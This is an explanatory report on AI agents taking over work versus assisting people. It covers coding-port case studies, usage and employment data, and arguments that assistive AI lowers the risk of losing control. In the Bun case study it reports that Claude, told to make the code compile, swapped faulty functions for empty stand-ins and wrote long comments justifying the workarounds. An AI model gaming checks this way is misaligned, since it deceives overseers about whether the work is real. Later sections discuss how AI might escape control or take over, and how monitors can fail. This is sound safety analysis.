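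The old code was about 535,000 lines long. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, repeating a cycle in which one copy wrote or fixed a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections. The agents first got the new code to compile, then got simple commands to run, and finally worked through Bun's roughly 60,000 existing tests, which they could run as often as they liked. After 11 days every test passed, and Sumner merged the new code.

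Sumner was more involved than "one engineer supervising" might suggest. He set up the cycles and watched them closely. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He read much of the code alongside the original, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences, confirmed that the tests were running, and tried the program by hand. He also made the decision to merge.

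The port introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed, and the team has since fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, Rust silently removed from the finished product an instruction that had worked in the version developers use for testing. In another, an agent left in a temporary number that cut the maximum number of file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. The reviewing agents may have missed the same problems as the agents that wrote the code.

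Overall, though, the port worked. Sumner counts 128 old bugs that the new version of Bun fixes, and Anthropic has shipped that version inside Claude Code since June. Willison (2026), an independent developer, found it in his own copy of Claude Code.

Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. He says Bun would never have done that, so the port did not save three years of pay. Porting by hand would also have stopped improvements to the old program for a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites tend to overrun because colleagues keep adding features to the old program that the new one then has to copy. A project planned for nine months can take more than two years. An 11-day port mostly avoids this problem, so part of the gain came from speed rather than cheaper labour.

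### GitHub: 800,000 lines that nobody read in full

GitHub moved more slowly and kept more people involved. It rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent, replacing TypeScript with more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size would have been unaffordable before agents.

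| | Bun | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimated time without agents | Three engineers, about a year | A whole team, one to two years |
| How the new code arrived | All at once | One component at a time |
| Who led the work | One engineer, throughout | One engineer, for about three weeks in total |

The $120,000 does not include anyone's pay. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Toub also put in roughly three weeks of his own time and had help from a team. According to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), teammates reviewed the work and built the connections that let other software use the new code. GitHub's publicity, however, credited "just one engineer and a team of agents".

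The team replaced one component at a time in the live product. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, and Engineer's Codex reports 135 releases during the migration. Users were therefore running parts of the new code long before the migration was finished, and a fault would have been easier to trace than if the whole program had changed at once.

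As Jovanović points out, no human read all 800,000 lines. Reading them at 500 lines an hour would take one person 1,600 hours, or about 40 working weeks. At that speed, Toub could have read about 7% of the code in three weeks if he had done nothing else. The team relied on automated tests for much of the rest. People did review the project, but a reviewer who approves a component after seeing its tests pass knows less about it than one who has read it.

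Rewrites suit this kind of review unusually well. Engineer's Codex explains that the old program serves as a specification, so agents can compare their version with it thousands of times without asking anyone. Agents tend to miss behaviour that the old program had but nobody wrote down or tested. For a new product, people first have to decide what it should do, and they often change their minds after seeing a version. Success on rewrites is therefore weak evidence of how much new software agents could build alone.

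### Google DeepMind's everyday code

Records of a company's ordinary work show what is typical better than its showpiece projects do. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

Both figures can be true because writing code is only part of making a change. An engineer might describe a fault, let an agent write 200 lines to fix it, notice that the fix slows down another program, and ask for a different approach. AI would have written every line, but the change would have been wrong without the engineer. Only about 12% of changes were made without such help. If the changes that need people also take most of the time, human time still limits how fast the laboratory can work.

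DeepMind also saw no significant acceleration in its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it credited an unusually good result from one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

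The two statements conflict more about how much AI contributes than about how independently it works. The News International describes AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors, which is compatible with a person steering nearly nine in ten changes. The October report deserves more weight on how much AI contributes because it rests on measurements, although newer models may have changed the amount since.

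### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has automated driving more fully than most firms have automated office work. Its driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

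Waymo's safety data is among the best evidence that a machine can do a dangerous job without a person directing each step. It covers a huge number of trips and measures harm directly. But the results apply to the roads and conditions Waymo has chosen for its cars.

Waymo's driverless cars have had more trouble on freeways than on city streets. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no crashes or injuries. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets.

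A good average can hide a weakness that Waymo's cars have in common. They share their software, so a situation that confuses one may confuse many. Human drivers make mistakes one at a time, and most would understand what a row of police cars means. Uniformity also has an advantage, since the company could withdraw every car from freeways at once.

People also still support the service. Waymo explained in *Fleet response* (2024) that a car in an unusual situation can request help from a remote worker, for example to find the best way past a blocked lane. The worker answers but the car still does the driving, so a few people can support many cars. However, nothing would prompt a car to request help if it mistook a closed road for an open one.

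### Klarna and the missing failures

Companies rarely publish accounts of delegation that went badly, so their records are a poor guide to the odds of success. Suppose 100 firms try a large rewrite with agents and 40 succeed. If half of the successful firms write about it but only one in twenty of the others do, readers will see 20 successes and 3 failures, an apparent success rate of 87%. Sumner and Toub also work for companies that sell the agents they used. Their accounts show that such projects are possible, and Sumner is frank about what went wrong, but neither account shows how often other firms would succeed. The Remote Labor Index avoids this selective reporting because Mazeika and colleagues chose the projects before any agent attempted them.

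Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is one of the few companies to have publicly reconsidered automating work. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the assistant's first month, and said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

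Klarna kept the assistant, although many retellings treat its return to hiring as a firm giving up on automation. In November 2025 the company put the assistant's work at the equivalent of 853 full-time staff, more than before it resumed hiring. Both staff figures measure how many chats the assistant handled, not how well it handled them, so neither would have shown the drop in quality that led Klarna to hire again.

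## Usage, employment and productivity data

Most company case studies come from firms with good results to advertise. Usage logs and payroll records are less selective because they cover millions of people, including those for whom AI worked badly, but they contain far less detail about each case.

### How Anthropic sorts conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, is one of the most detailed public records of AI use. Anthropic has Claude read samples of anonymised transcripts, match each one to a task in the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations, and assign it to one of five patterns of use. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) sorts these patterns into two groups.

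| Pattern | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

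The automation group roughly matches delegation, and the augmentation group assistive use. But the labels describe only the conversation. If a tourist has Claude translate a menu, it counts as automation even though no translator lost work, and a transcript rarely shows whether the user checked the result.

In August 2025, 77% of business use through Claude's application programming interface (API) was automation. The API lets a company's own software send requests to the model, often without anyone typing them. In the chat product, Claude.ai, 49% of conversations were automation and 47% were augmentation. The 77% excludes any chat use by employees, so it is not the automated share of all business use.

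### The series through 2026

Appel and colleagues noted that automation overtook augmentation in chat for the first time in August 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported the following January that the lead had not lasted.

| Claude.ai conversations | Augmentation | Automation | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

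By February 2026 augmentation had risen slightly to 53%, according to PPC Land. Anthropic suggests that new features such as file creation and memory may have encouraged people to collaborate more. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months delegated less and iterated more than newer users, which contradicted its earlier guess that experience leads to delegation.

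The chat figures could also shift because delegated work moves elsewhere. Suppose 50 of 100 chats are automated, and 20 of those are programming jobs that users move to Claude Code. The automated share of the remaining chats falls from 50% to 37.5%, although nobody has become less willing to delegate. The March report describes programming moving from chat to the API, where Claude Code accounts for much of the traffic.

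Automation still dominated API traffic in November 2025, but its share had fallen sharply by February 2026. This may not mean that firms were delegating less. Claude Code splits one programming job into many small requests, and Anthropic's system labels each as a separate task. If many of those requests look like back-and-forth, a fully delegated job could add to the augmentation count.

Anthropic's latest report, from June 2026, gives no overall split between augmentation and automation in its main text. Anthropic (2026) says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, and rates how much Claude decides by itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than other conversations, and about two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of work. The median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13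 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that does so has one user prompt. Some of the gap in scores remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, so the product itself seems to affect how much people delegate.

People stay involved in well-paid work, at least outside Claude Code, where they delegate most. With Claude Code excluded, users took 1.53 times as many turns in conversations about the tasks of higher-wage occupations as in those about lower-wage occupations, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn. Anthropic thinks this looks more like augmentation than displacement.

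### How the same source gives 78.7% augmentation

In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) classify 78.7% of AI interactions in data from the Anthropic Economic Index as augmentation. Their figure differs from Anthropic's mostly because Jadhav and Danve count feedback loops, which make up 32.5% of the total, as augmentation, since a person is still refining the result. Anthropic counts them as automation, since the user has handed over the task. Reclassifying feedback loops as automation gives 53.8% automation and 46.2% augmentation.

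Jadhav and Danve also count 3,364 tasks and don't describe weighting them by how often people bring each one to Claude. Suppose Claude has 900 conversations about fixing software, 60% of them automation, and 100 about wedding speeches, 10% of them automation. The automated share is 55% if each conversation counts equally, but 35% if each task does. Equal weighting of tasks may explain why feedback loops are nearly a third of Jadhav and Danve's total but only about 10 to 14% of Anthropic's chat conversations.

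The measured automated share also depends on other choices of method. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses Anthropic's data from August 2025 and gets an automated share of about 40% in chat and 70% in the API, compared with Anthropic's own 49% and 77%. When Appel and colleagues had an older version of Claude classify the August chats, the automated share was 45% instead of 49%, a difference as large as the drop in the automated share between August and November.

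Weighting can also change whether two measures agree. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) estimates where technology could substitute for workers. It finds that these estimates rise with Anthropic's automation share when every category of work counts equally, but that the relationship is too imprecise to rely on when categories are weighted by how much people use Claude for them.

A figure such as "78.7% augmentation" therefore means little without the definition of augmentation used. The gap between chat and the API is more informative, because it is much larger than the difference between the two classifiers and appears in both counts of the August data. None of these percentages measures economic value, since a conversation about a recipe counts as much as one that replaces a week of accounting work.

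### What workers report and want

Surveys of the whole workforce are a better guide to how many people use AI than data on Claude's users, who are not typical workers. Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 Gallup survey in which 40% of US employees said they used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier. These figures measure how widely AI has spread, but not whether workers get advice from it or hand whole tasks to it.

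Anthropic's June report includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users on what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half hoped for meaningful work in collaboration with AI, careers that still mattered, or new industries and jobs. Just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. Many evidently want both, which makes sense if they would like to choose which tasks to give up. An accountant, for example, might be glad to stop entering receipts but want to keep advising clients.

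About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Their hopes may differ a lot from those of nurses or warehouse staff. The question also did not cover specific tasks.

Respondents who delegated the most were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding another job. They were as likely as others to say that they learned more with AI. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people who delegated learned less, but respondents may misjudge their own learning, as programmers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI saved them time. Anthropic acknowledges that skills could erode without people noticing. The optimists may also be people in secure jobs who can delegate with little risk. Over a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had more than a 60% chance of losing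 their job within a year.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known employment study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first released in August 2025. They use records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They rank occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to AI, then compare employment across them since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

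By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and risen about 10% in the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 19%, because if each group had started with 100 young workers, the exposed group would now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the other group's 110. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied grew by about 6%.

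The first version of the study found a gap of 13%, and a later one found 16%, but those figures were adjusted for changes at each firm, so they aren't directly comparable with the new one. By the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. It has grown mainly because firms hire fewer young people, not because more of them leave or lose their jobs. Base pay has hardly diverged.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use Anthropic's labels to separate occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks from those where they mostly use it for help. The table shows how much faster or slower employment grew in occupations with one standard deviation more of each kind of use, holding the other kind and overall use constant.

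| Age | More automating use | More augmenting use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 9.8 points slower | No clear difference |
| 26–30 | 3.6 points slower | No clear difference |
| 41–49 | No clear difference | 2.4 points faster |
| 50 and over | No clear difference | 1.5 points faster |

This is the most direct employment evidence that the two paths differ, and later releases of Anthropic's data give similar results. It is also less vulnerable to the measurement problem than the overall percentages, because the ranking of occupations stays about the same if a classifier labels too much use as automation in every occupation. But the ranking is based on how users around the world talk to one company's AI, so we can't tell from it whether a particular American employer replaced anyone.

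Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for knowledge people can learn from textbooks and complements knowledge they gain through practice. New graduates have mostly textbook knowledge. This would explain how the same system could help a senior lawyer and make a firm less keen to hire a junior one.

Studies with other methods also find different effects across kinds of work. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research in which employers wanted fewer workers and simpler skills in occupations prone to automation, and more workers and more complex skills in those prone to augmentation. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that after ChatGPT came out, demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine learning programmers rose 24%. The increased demand for these programmers is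 an example of people gaining from work that AI creates.

In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude also described reduced hiring but few layoffs. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior posts now make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose, but even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Other firms may be heading the same way, though few have as much reason to reorganise around Claude.

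### Did AI cause the gap?

Critics of the payroll study point out that exposed occupations were already deteriorating before ChatGPT (*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the two groups of occupations diverged earlier, especially during the pandemic, but reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen below it.

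Interest rates are another possible cause because they began rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined this explanation in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) and tested it again in August. Young workers' employment grew 17.9 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and 17.8 points less after they adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in goods-producing industries.

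Education is a more serious problem. When the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 17.9-point difference shrinks to 9.1 points and is no longer clearly different from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt the market for graduates, or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The data can't distinguish these explanations. The comparison of automating and augmenting uses doesn't adjust for education, so it could have the same weakness.

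The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the payroll records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, adds that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the researchers set up the analysis. They call their findings descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

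In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to look for an effect of AI on recent graduates' employment in summer 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

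These results can be compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who can't find programming work and takes a hospital job is employed, so unemployment doesn't rise even though exposed occupations have lost a young worker. In the payroll data, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own analysis also fits this pattern, with no clear rise in unemployment in exposed occupations but about 14% slower hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into the most exposed ones.

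The evidence for a gap among young workers is fairly strong, at least in large firms. The evidence that AI caused the gap is weaker, and the evidence that uses that automate work in particular caused it is weaker still. If all three claims are true, automation can affect workers without firms dismissing anyone, and layoff counts may not include the people who lose out.

### Output per hour and the labour share

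US output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026). That is at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. McCrory estimated that current use of AI could add 1.8 points to annual productivity growth. If it were already adding that much, everything else would account for only 0.3 points. More likely, the gains are still spreading slowly.

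Assistance and automation can produce the same productivity figure, since output per hour rises whether a tool speeds people up or software takes over some of their work. Productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as new equipment, or workers moving to more productive firms.

In the same quarter, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country. The International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year in which the share falls below half since records began in 1929. Automation would push the share down, as Acemoglu and colleagues predict, but the labour share was already falling decades before ChatGPT.

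The labour share can fall while pay rises and nobody loses a task. If pay grows by 3% and total income by 5%, a labour share of 50% drops to about 49%. This could happen because chip makers earn record profits from the AI boom, or because workers with better tools lack the bargaining power to claim much of what they add. An economy that uses AI mainly to assist people can therefore still have a low labour share.

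Distinguishing augmentation from automation would require data on how individual firms use AI and what happens to their workers afterwards. Even with such data, comparing firms would be difficult because those that adopt AI may have been growing faster anyway. If adopters take customers from other firms, jobs could also rise at the adopters while falling in the industry as a whole.

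## The argument that assistive AI lowers the risk of losing control

Economists mostly favour assistive AI for its effects on output and pay, but some AI researchers favour it because they think people are less likely to lose control of it. To escape human control, a system would need dangerous abilities, a tendency to use them against people's wishes, and an opportunity to do so. An assistant that only answers questions has few opportunities, and if its developers never trained it to pursue goals, it may lack the tendency too. People who still do the work themselves know enough to notice when something is wrong, and employers and governments that need their work have strong reason to listen to them. If such assistants can deliver most of the medicine, science and prosperity that people hope for, autonomous agents add a risk of catastrophe for a fairly small gain.

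### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) turns this argument into a political programme. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. He argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality (a broad range of tasks) and high intelligence (skill at mental work). He wants governments to stop anyone from building AI that has all three at or above the level of the best humans. Developers would instead build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three.

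| Example | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | No | No | Yes |
| Human expert | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Aguirre thinks people are so effective because they combine these three properties, and that a machine with all three could replace them wholesale. His line for safety is therefore close to the economists' line between helping workers and replacing them, but not the same. A driverless taxi, for example, takes over a driver's whole job but is far too narrow to worry Aguirre. He expects large job losses over a period of years even if governments adopt his plan.

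Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous than those with one, and he thinks managing them will take major effort. The leading models already have two, since they are general and match experts in many fields, so autonomy is the only property that developers could still hold back. It is also the easiest of the three to add later, because it depends partly on software and permissions that a customer can change.

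In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre writes that guaranteed human control requires people to be centrally involved in what the system does and not to delegate important decisions to it. Where the system acts by itself, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do. He means that they must give a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers do for aircraft.

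An AI system that acts often must have a very small chance of exceeding its limits on each action. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding its limits each time it acts. If it acts 100,000 times a day, it will exceed them about once every ten days.

Aguirre hopes to get much closer to zero with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as that a person can shut it down. He says this already works for short programs and simple properties, and he expects AI to help extend it to the software around a model and eventually to AI itself. But even a perfect proof covers only the property it states, so proving that a person can shut down a system doesn't show that anyone will do so in time.

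He also thinks people would lose surprisingly little by stopping at tools. Biologists and chemists with powerful tools could speed up medicine without a data centre full of artificial biologists. He admits that some cures would come later and considers this a real loss. If AGI turns out to offer something that tools can't, people could still build it once they know how to do it safely, whereas a disaster might be permanent. This is a good argument for delay, but it doesn't show that little would be lost by waiting, and RAND's simulations suggest that the lost output could be very large.

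In May 2026 Aguirre's institute published the essay series *A Better Path for AI*. The series builds on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories include trade unions and religious groups as well as AI safety organisations. According to the launch announcement, reposted by Donline (2026), the essays propose an "autonomy-responsibility framework" that would give companies a financial reason to prefer controllable tools to autonomous agents. Oversight requirements would rise with a system's capability and risk, and limits on computing power would prevent the development of superintelligence. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute interview about the series, Aguirre also argues for tools built for particular purposes, limits on access to AI, and guardrails outside the AI system.

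### An AI that explains but does not act

Aguirre would mostly limit what AI systems may do, whereas the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system that has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

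Suppose the system gives one theory of a disease a 70% chance of being true and another 30%. The first implies that a drug has a 90% chance of working, and the second implies 20%. The system then estimates the drug's chance of working as 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20%, or 69%. It gets no reward for pleasing the person who asked, or for what happens to the drug afterwards.

A forecast can still change events. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. They would also keep its training objective independent of its effects on the real world, so that it can't learn to make its forecasts come true. However, these forecasts may be wrong in the real world, where people read them and act on them.

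Bengio and his colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current systems can become more prone to deception with more training. The proposal is a research plan and contains no test of a finished system. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to carry it out.

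Scientist AI could coexist with agents. Besides helping human scientists, it could act as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it to find safer ways to build superintelligent AI. If they succeed, people may be able to trust agents, and the choice between tools and agents would matter less.

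Today's assistants are not Scientist AIs. Most run on the same models as agents, and developers train those models to complete tasks and give answers that people like. Bengio's arguments therefore don't show that an ordinary chatbot is safe.

### What an assistant can't do

An AI system without passwords or access to other software can't send money, delete records or copy itself to another computer, whatever it might be trying to do. This is the simplest way assistance lowers the risk. But AI can also affect the world through the people it advises. A programmer who runs 5,000 lines of AI-written code without reading them gives the AI nearly as much influence as if it had run the code itself.

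Restricting an AI's actions does little to prevent deliberate misuse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. For example, a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon is assistive AI with a human in charge, but that person intends harm.

Human involvement also slows AI down, which limits the damage from mistakes that somebody eventually discovers. Suppose an AI system misreads a new refund policy and nobody notices for eight hours. An agent that issues 10,000 refunds an hour could make 80,000 bad payments. If a worker takes 30 seconds to approve each one, it could make at most 960. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the speed and volume of an agent's actions can exceed what the legally responsible person can supervise, even when one person oversees a single agent. The slower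 pace doesn't help with mistakes that nobody ever notices, and a firm that assists workers rather than replacing them gives up the speed of full automation.

Assistants may also need less training in pursuing long-range goals. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many approaches and the training strengthens those that score well. Bengio and colleagues worry that almost any long-range goal gives a capable agent a reason to keep running and gain resources, because both help it achieve the goal. A system trained only to answer the question in front of it has less reason to do either.

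This protection is potentially the most valuable of the three, because it would reduce AI's tendency to escape control and not just its opportunity to do so. Current products are also least likely to provide it. If a company trains a model to work alone for days, selling it as a chat assistant doesn't undo that training. Training on short answers can also reward the wrong thing, as in the experiment where feedback from human evaluators made AI more persuasive but no more accurate.

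### Staying indispensable

Bargaining power links the economists' case to catastrophic risk. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system rebels. They argue that governments, companies and cultural institutions serve people fairly well partly because these institutions depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Each time AI replaces people in one of these roles, an institution has one less reason to serve them.

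Suppose, for example, that a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on work, and a general strike halves the work people do for a year. The government loses 40% of its revenue. If it gets only 10% from taxes on work and the rest from AI companies, the same strike costs it 5%. In the second case, the government has more reason to listen to the companies, which may want laws that let them replace more people. Such laws would weaken workers further.

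No one has to want this outcome for it to happen. A manager who automates to cut costs and a ministry that automates to save public money may both be acting sensibly. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that Drago wrote with Rudolf Laine, makes a similar argument about incentives. The title alludes to the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens because the states' money comes from oil.

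This is the Turing trap on a larger scale, and Kulveit and colleagues add that the loss of human influence could become irreversible. If they are right, building AI that keeps human labour valuable would improve safety as well as bring economic benefits.

To preserve workers' bargaining power, assistive AI has to be the kind that Acemoglu and colleagues call pro-worker. Human oversight is not enough. A company could dismiss 99 of its 100 accountants and have the last one approve what its AI agents do. If that accountant is careful, the company is well protected against an agent that misbehaves, but the other 99 have still lost their bargaining power. Conversely, a tool that creates work for thousands of people could run on a model with dangerous tendencies.

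The argument also requires several steps that nobody has established. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegation doesn't by itself disempower anyone permanently, since people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace an AI system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, likewise thinks that showing radical disempowerment is likely would take more work. The resource curse has exceptions too. Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when it found oil. That is some reason for hope, but it also suggests that countries should strengthen their institutions before they stop needing workers.

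### Why tools may not stay tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, makes a detailed case against relying on tools. One of its arguments is that waiting for a person takes time and costs money, so firms with agents will outcompete firms with tools. Aguirre accepts that the incentive is strong. In *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that AI companies believe nobody will pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but that a firm will pay that much to replace an employee.

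Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent, which is a bigger problem for Scientist AI. Unlike a system that only analyses what people give it, an agent can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiments to try, and it can learn to make those choices better.

Bengio and colleagues reply that good predictions are enough to design good experiments. In the drug example, one theory implies a 90% chance of success and the other 20%, so a trial of that drug would give strong evidence about which theory is right. A trial for which both theories predict a 50% chance would give none. A system can therefore recommend the most informative trial without having any goals. Only testing can show whether this works as well as an agent's trial and error, and the answer could differ between drug research, where each trial takes years, and programming, where an agent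 can try a thousand things in an hour.

Advice can become a form of control if the adviser knows much more than its user. Suppose a minister asks an AI system for ways to cut energy prices, and it presents three of the twenty options it considered. The minister decides, but the system has already rejected seventeen options. This is dangerous only if something has skewed the selection, such as a hidden goal or a tendency to tell ministers what they like to hear. The minister could ask a second system, though one built by the same company might have the same bias. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) recommends first deciding whether AI should have any part in a safety-critical decision, and deliberately making AI harder to introduce.

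Another objection is that a little software can turn an assistant into an agent. A short program can ask a model for the next step, carry it out, report the result and ask again. Even a Scientist AI could be turned into an agent this way. Somebody could ask it how likely each of a hundred plans is to make money, have another program carry out the best one, and repeat the process. The combined system would have the goal of making money, even though the predictor itself would still have no goal.

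A developer that runs the model on its own computers can look for this and cut off the customer, but not once it has published the model's parameters. Aguirre therefore wants strong restrictions on which systems developers may release to the public. He acknowledges that these restrictions would also concentrate power in the companies that keep their models private.

A law that allowed companies to sell only assistants also wouldn't restrict how they use AI internally. AI companies use their own models to write code and do research, sometimes before anyone outside has access to them. A model that helps build its successor has access to training code and large amounts of computing power, which a customer service assistant does not. Bengio and colleagues consider it particularly dangerous to use agents to build smarter AI.

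### Liability and limits

Aguirre proposes countering the commercial pressure by changing which AI systems are profitable to build. Developers of AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm their systems cause, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Developers of more limited and controllable systems would have legal protection from this rule.

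Suppose an agent would earn its developer $50 million a year and a tool would earn $30 million. If insurance against the agent's accidents costs $25 million, the tool is more profitable. If the developer makes the agent safer and the premium falls to $10 million, the agent is again more profitable, as it should be. Liability remains weakest against catastrophes, which insurers have no past cases to use in pricing.

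Kolt (2026) gives another reason to include liability in the rules for agents. People usually rely on incentives, monitoring and the threat of penalties to keep lawyers, estate agents and other human agents honest. Kolt argues that these may not work on AI agents, which make decisions nobody can interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, an AI used to monitor another AI is open to the same risks as the system it monitors.

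Governments could also limit autonomy directly. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) shows what such a limit might look like in medicine. It describes five levels, which the table illustrates with hypothetical software for blood-thinning drugs.

| Level | What the software might do |
|---|---|
| Informational support | Display the guidelines |
| Advisory decision support | Recommend a dose for this patient |
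| Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the prescription for a doctor to approve |
| Bounded delegated action | Adjust the dose by itself within set limits |
| Adaptive autonomous management | Manage the treatment for months and revise its own plan |

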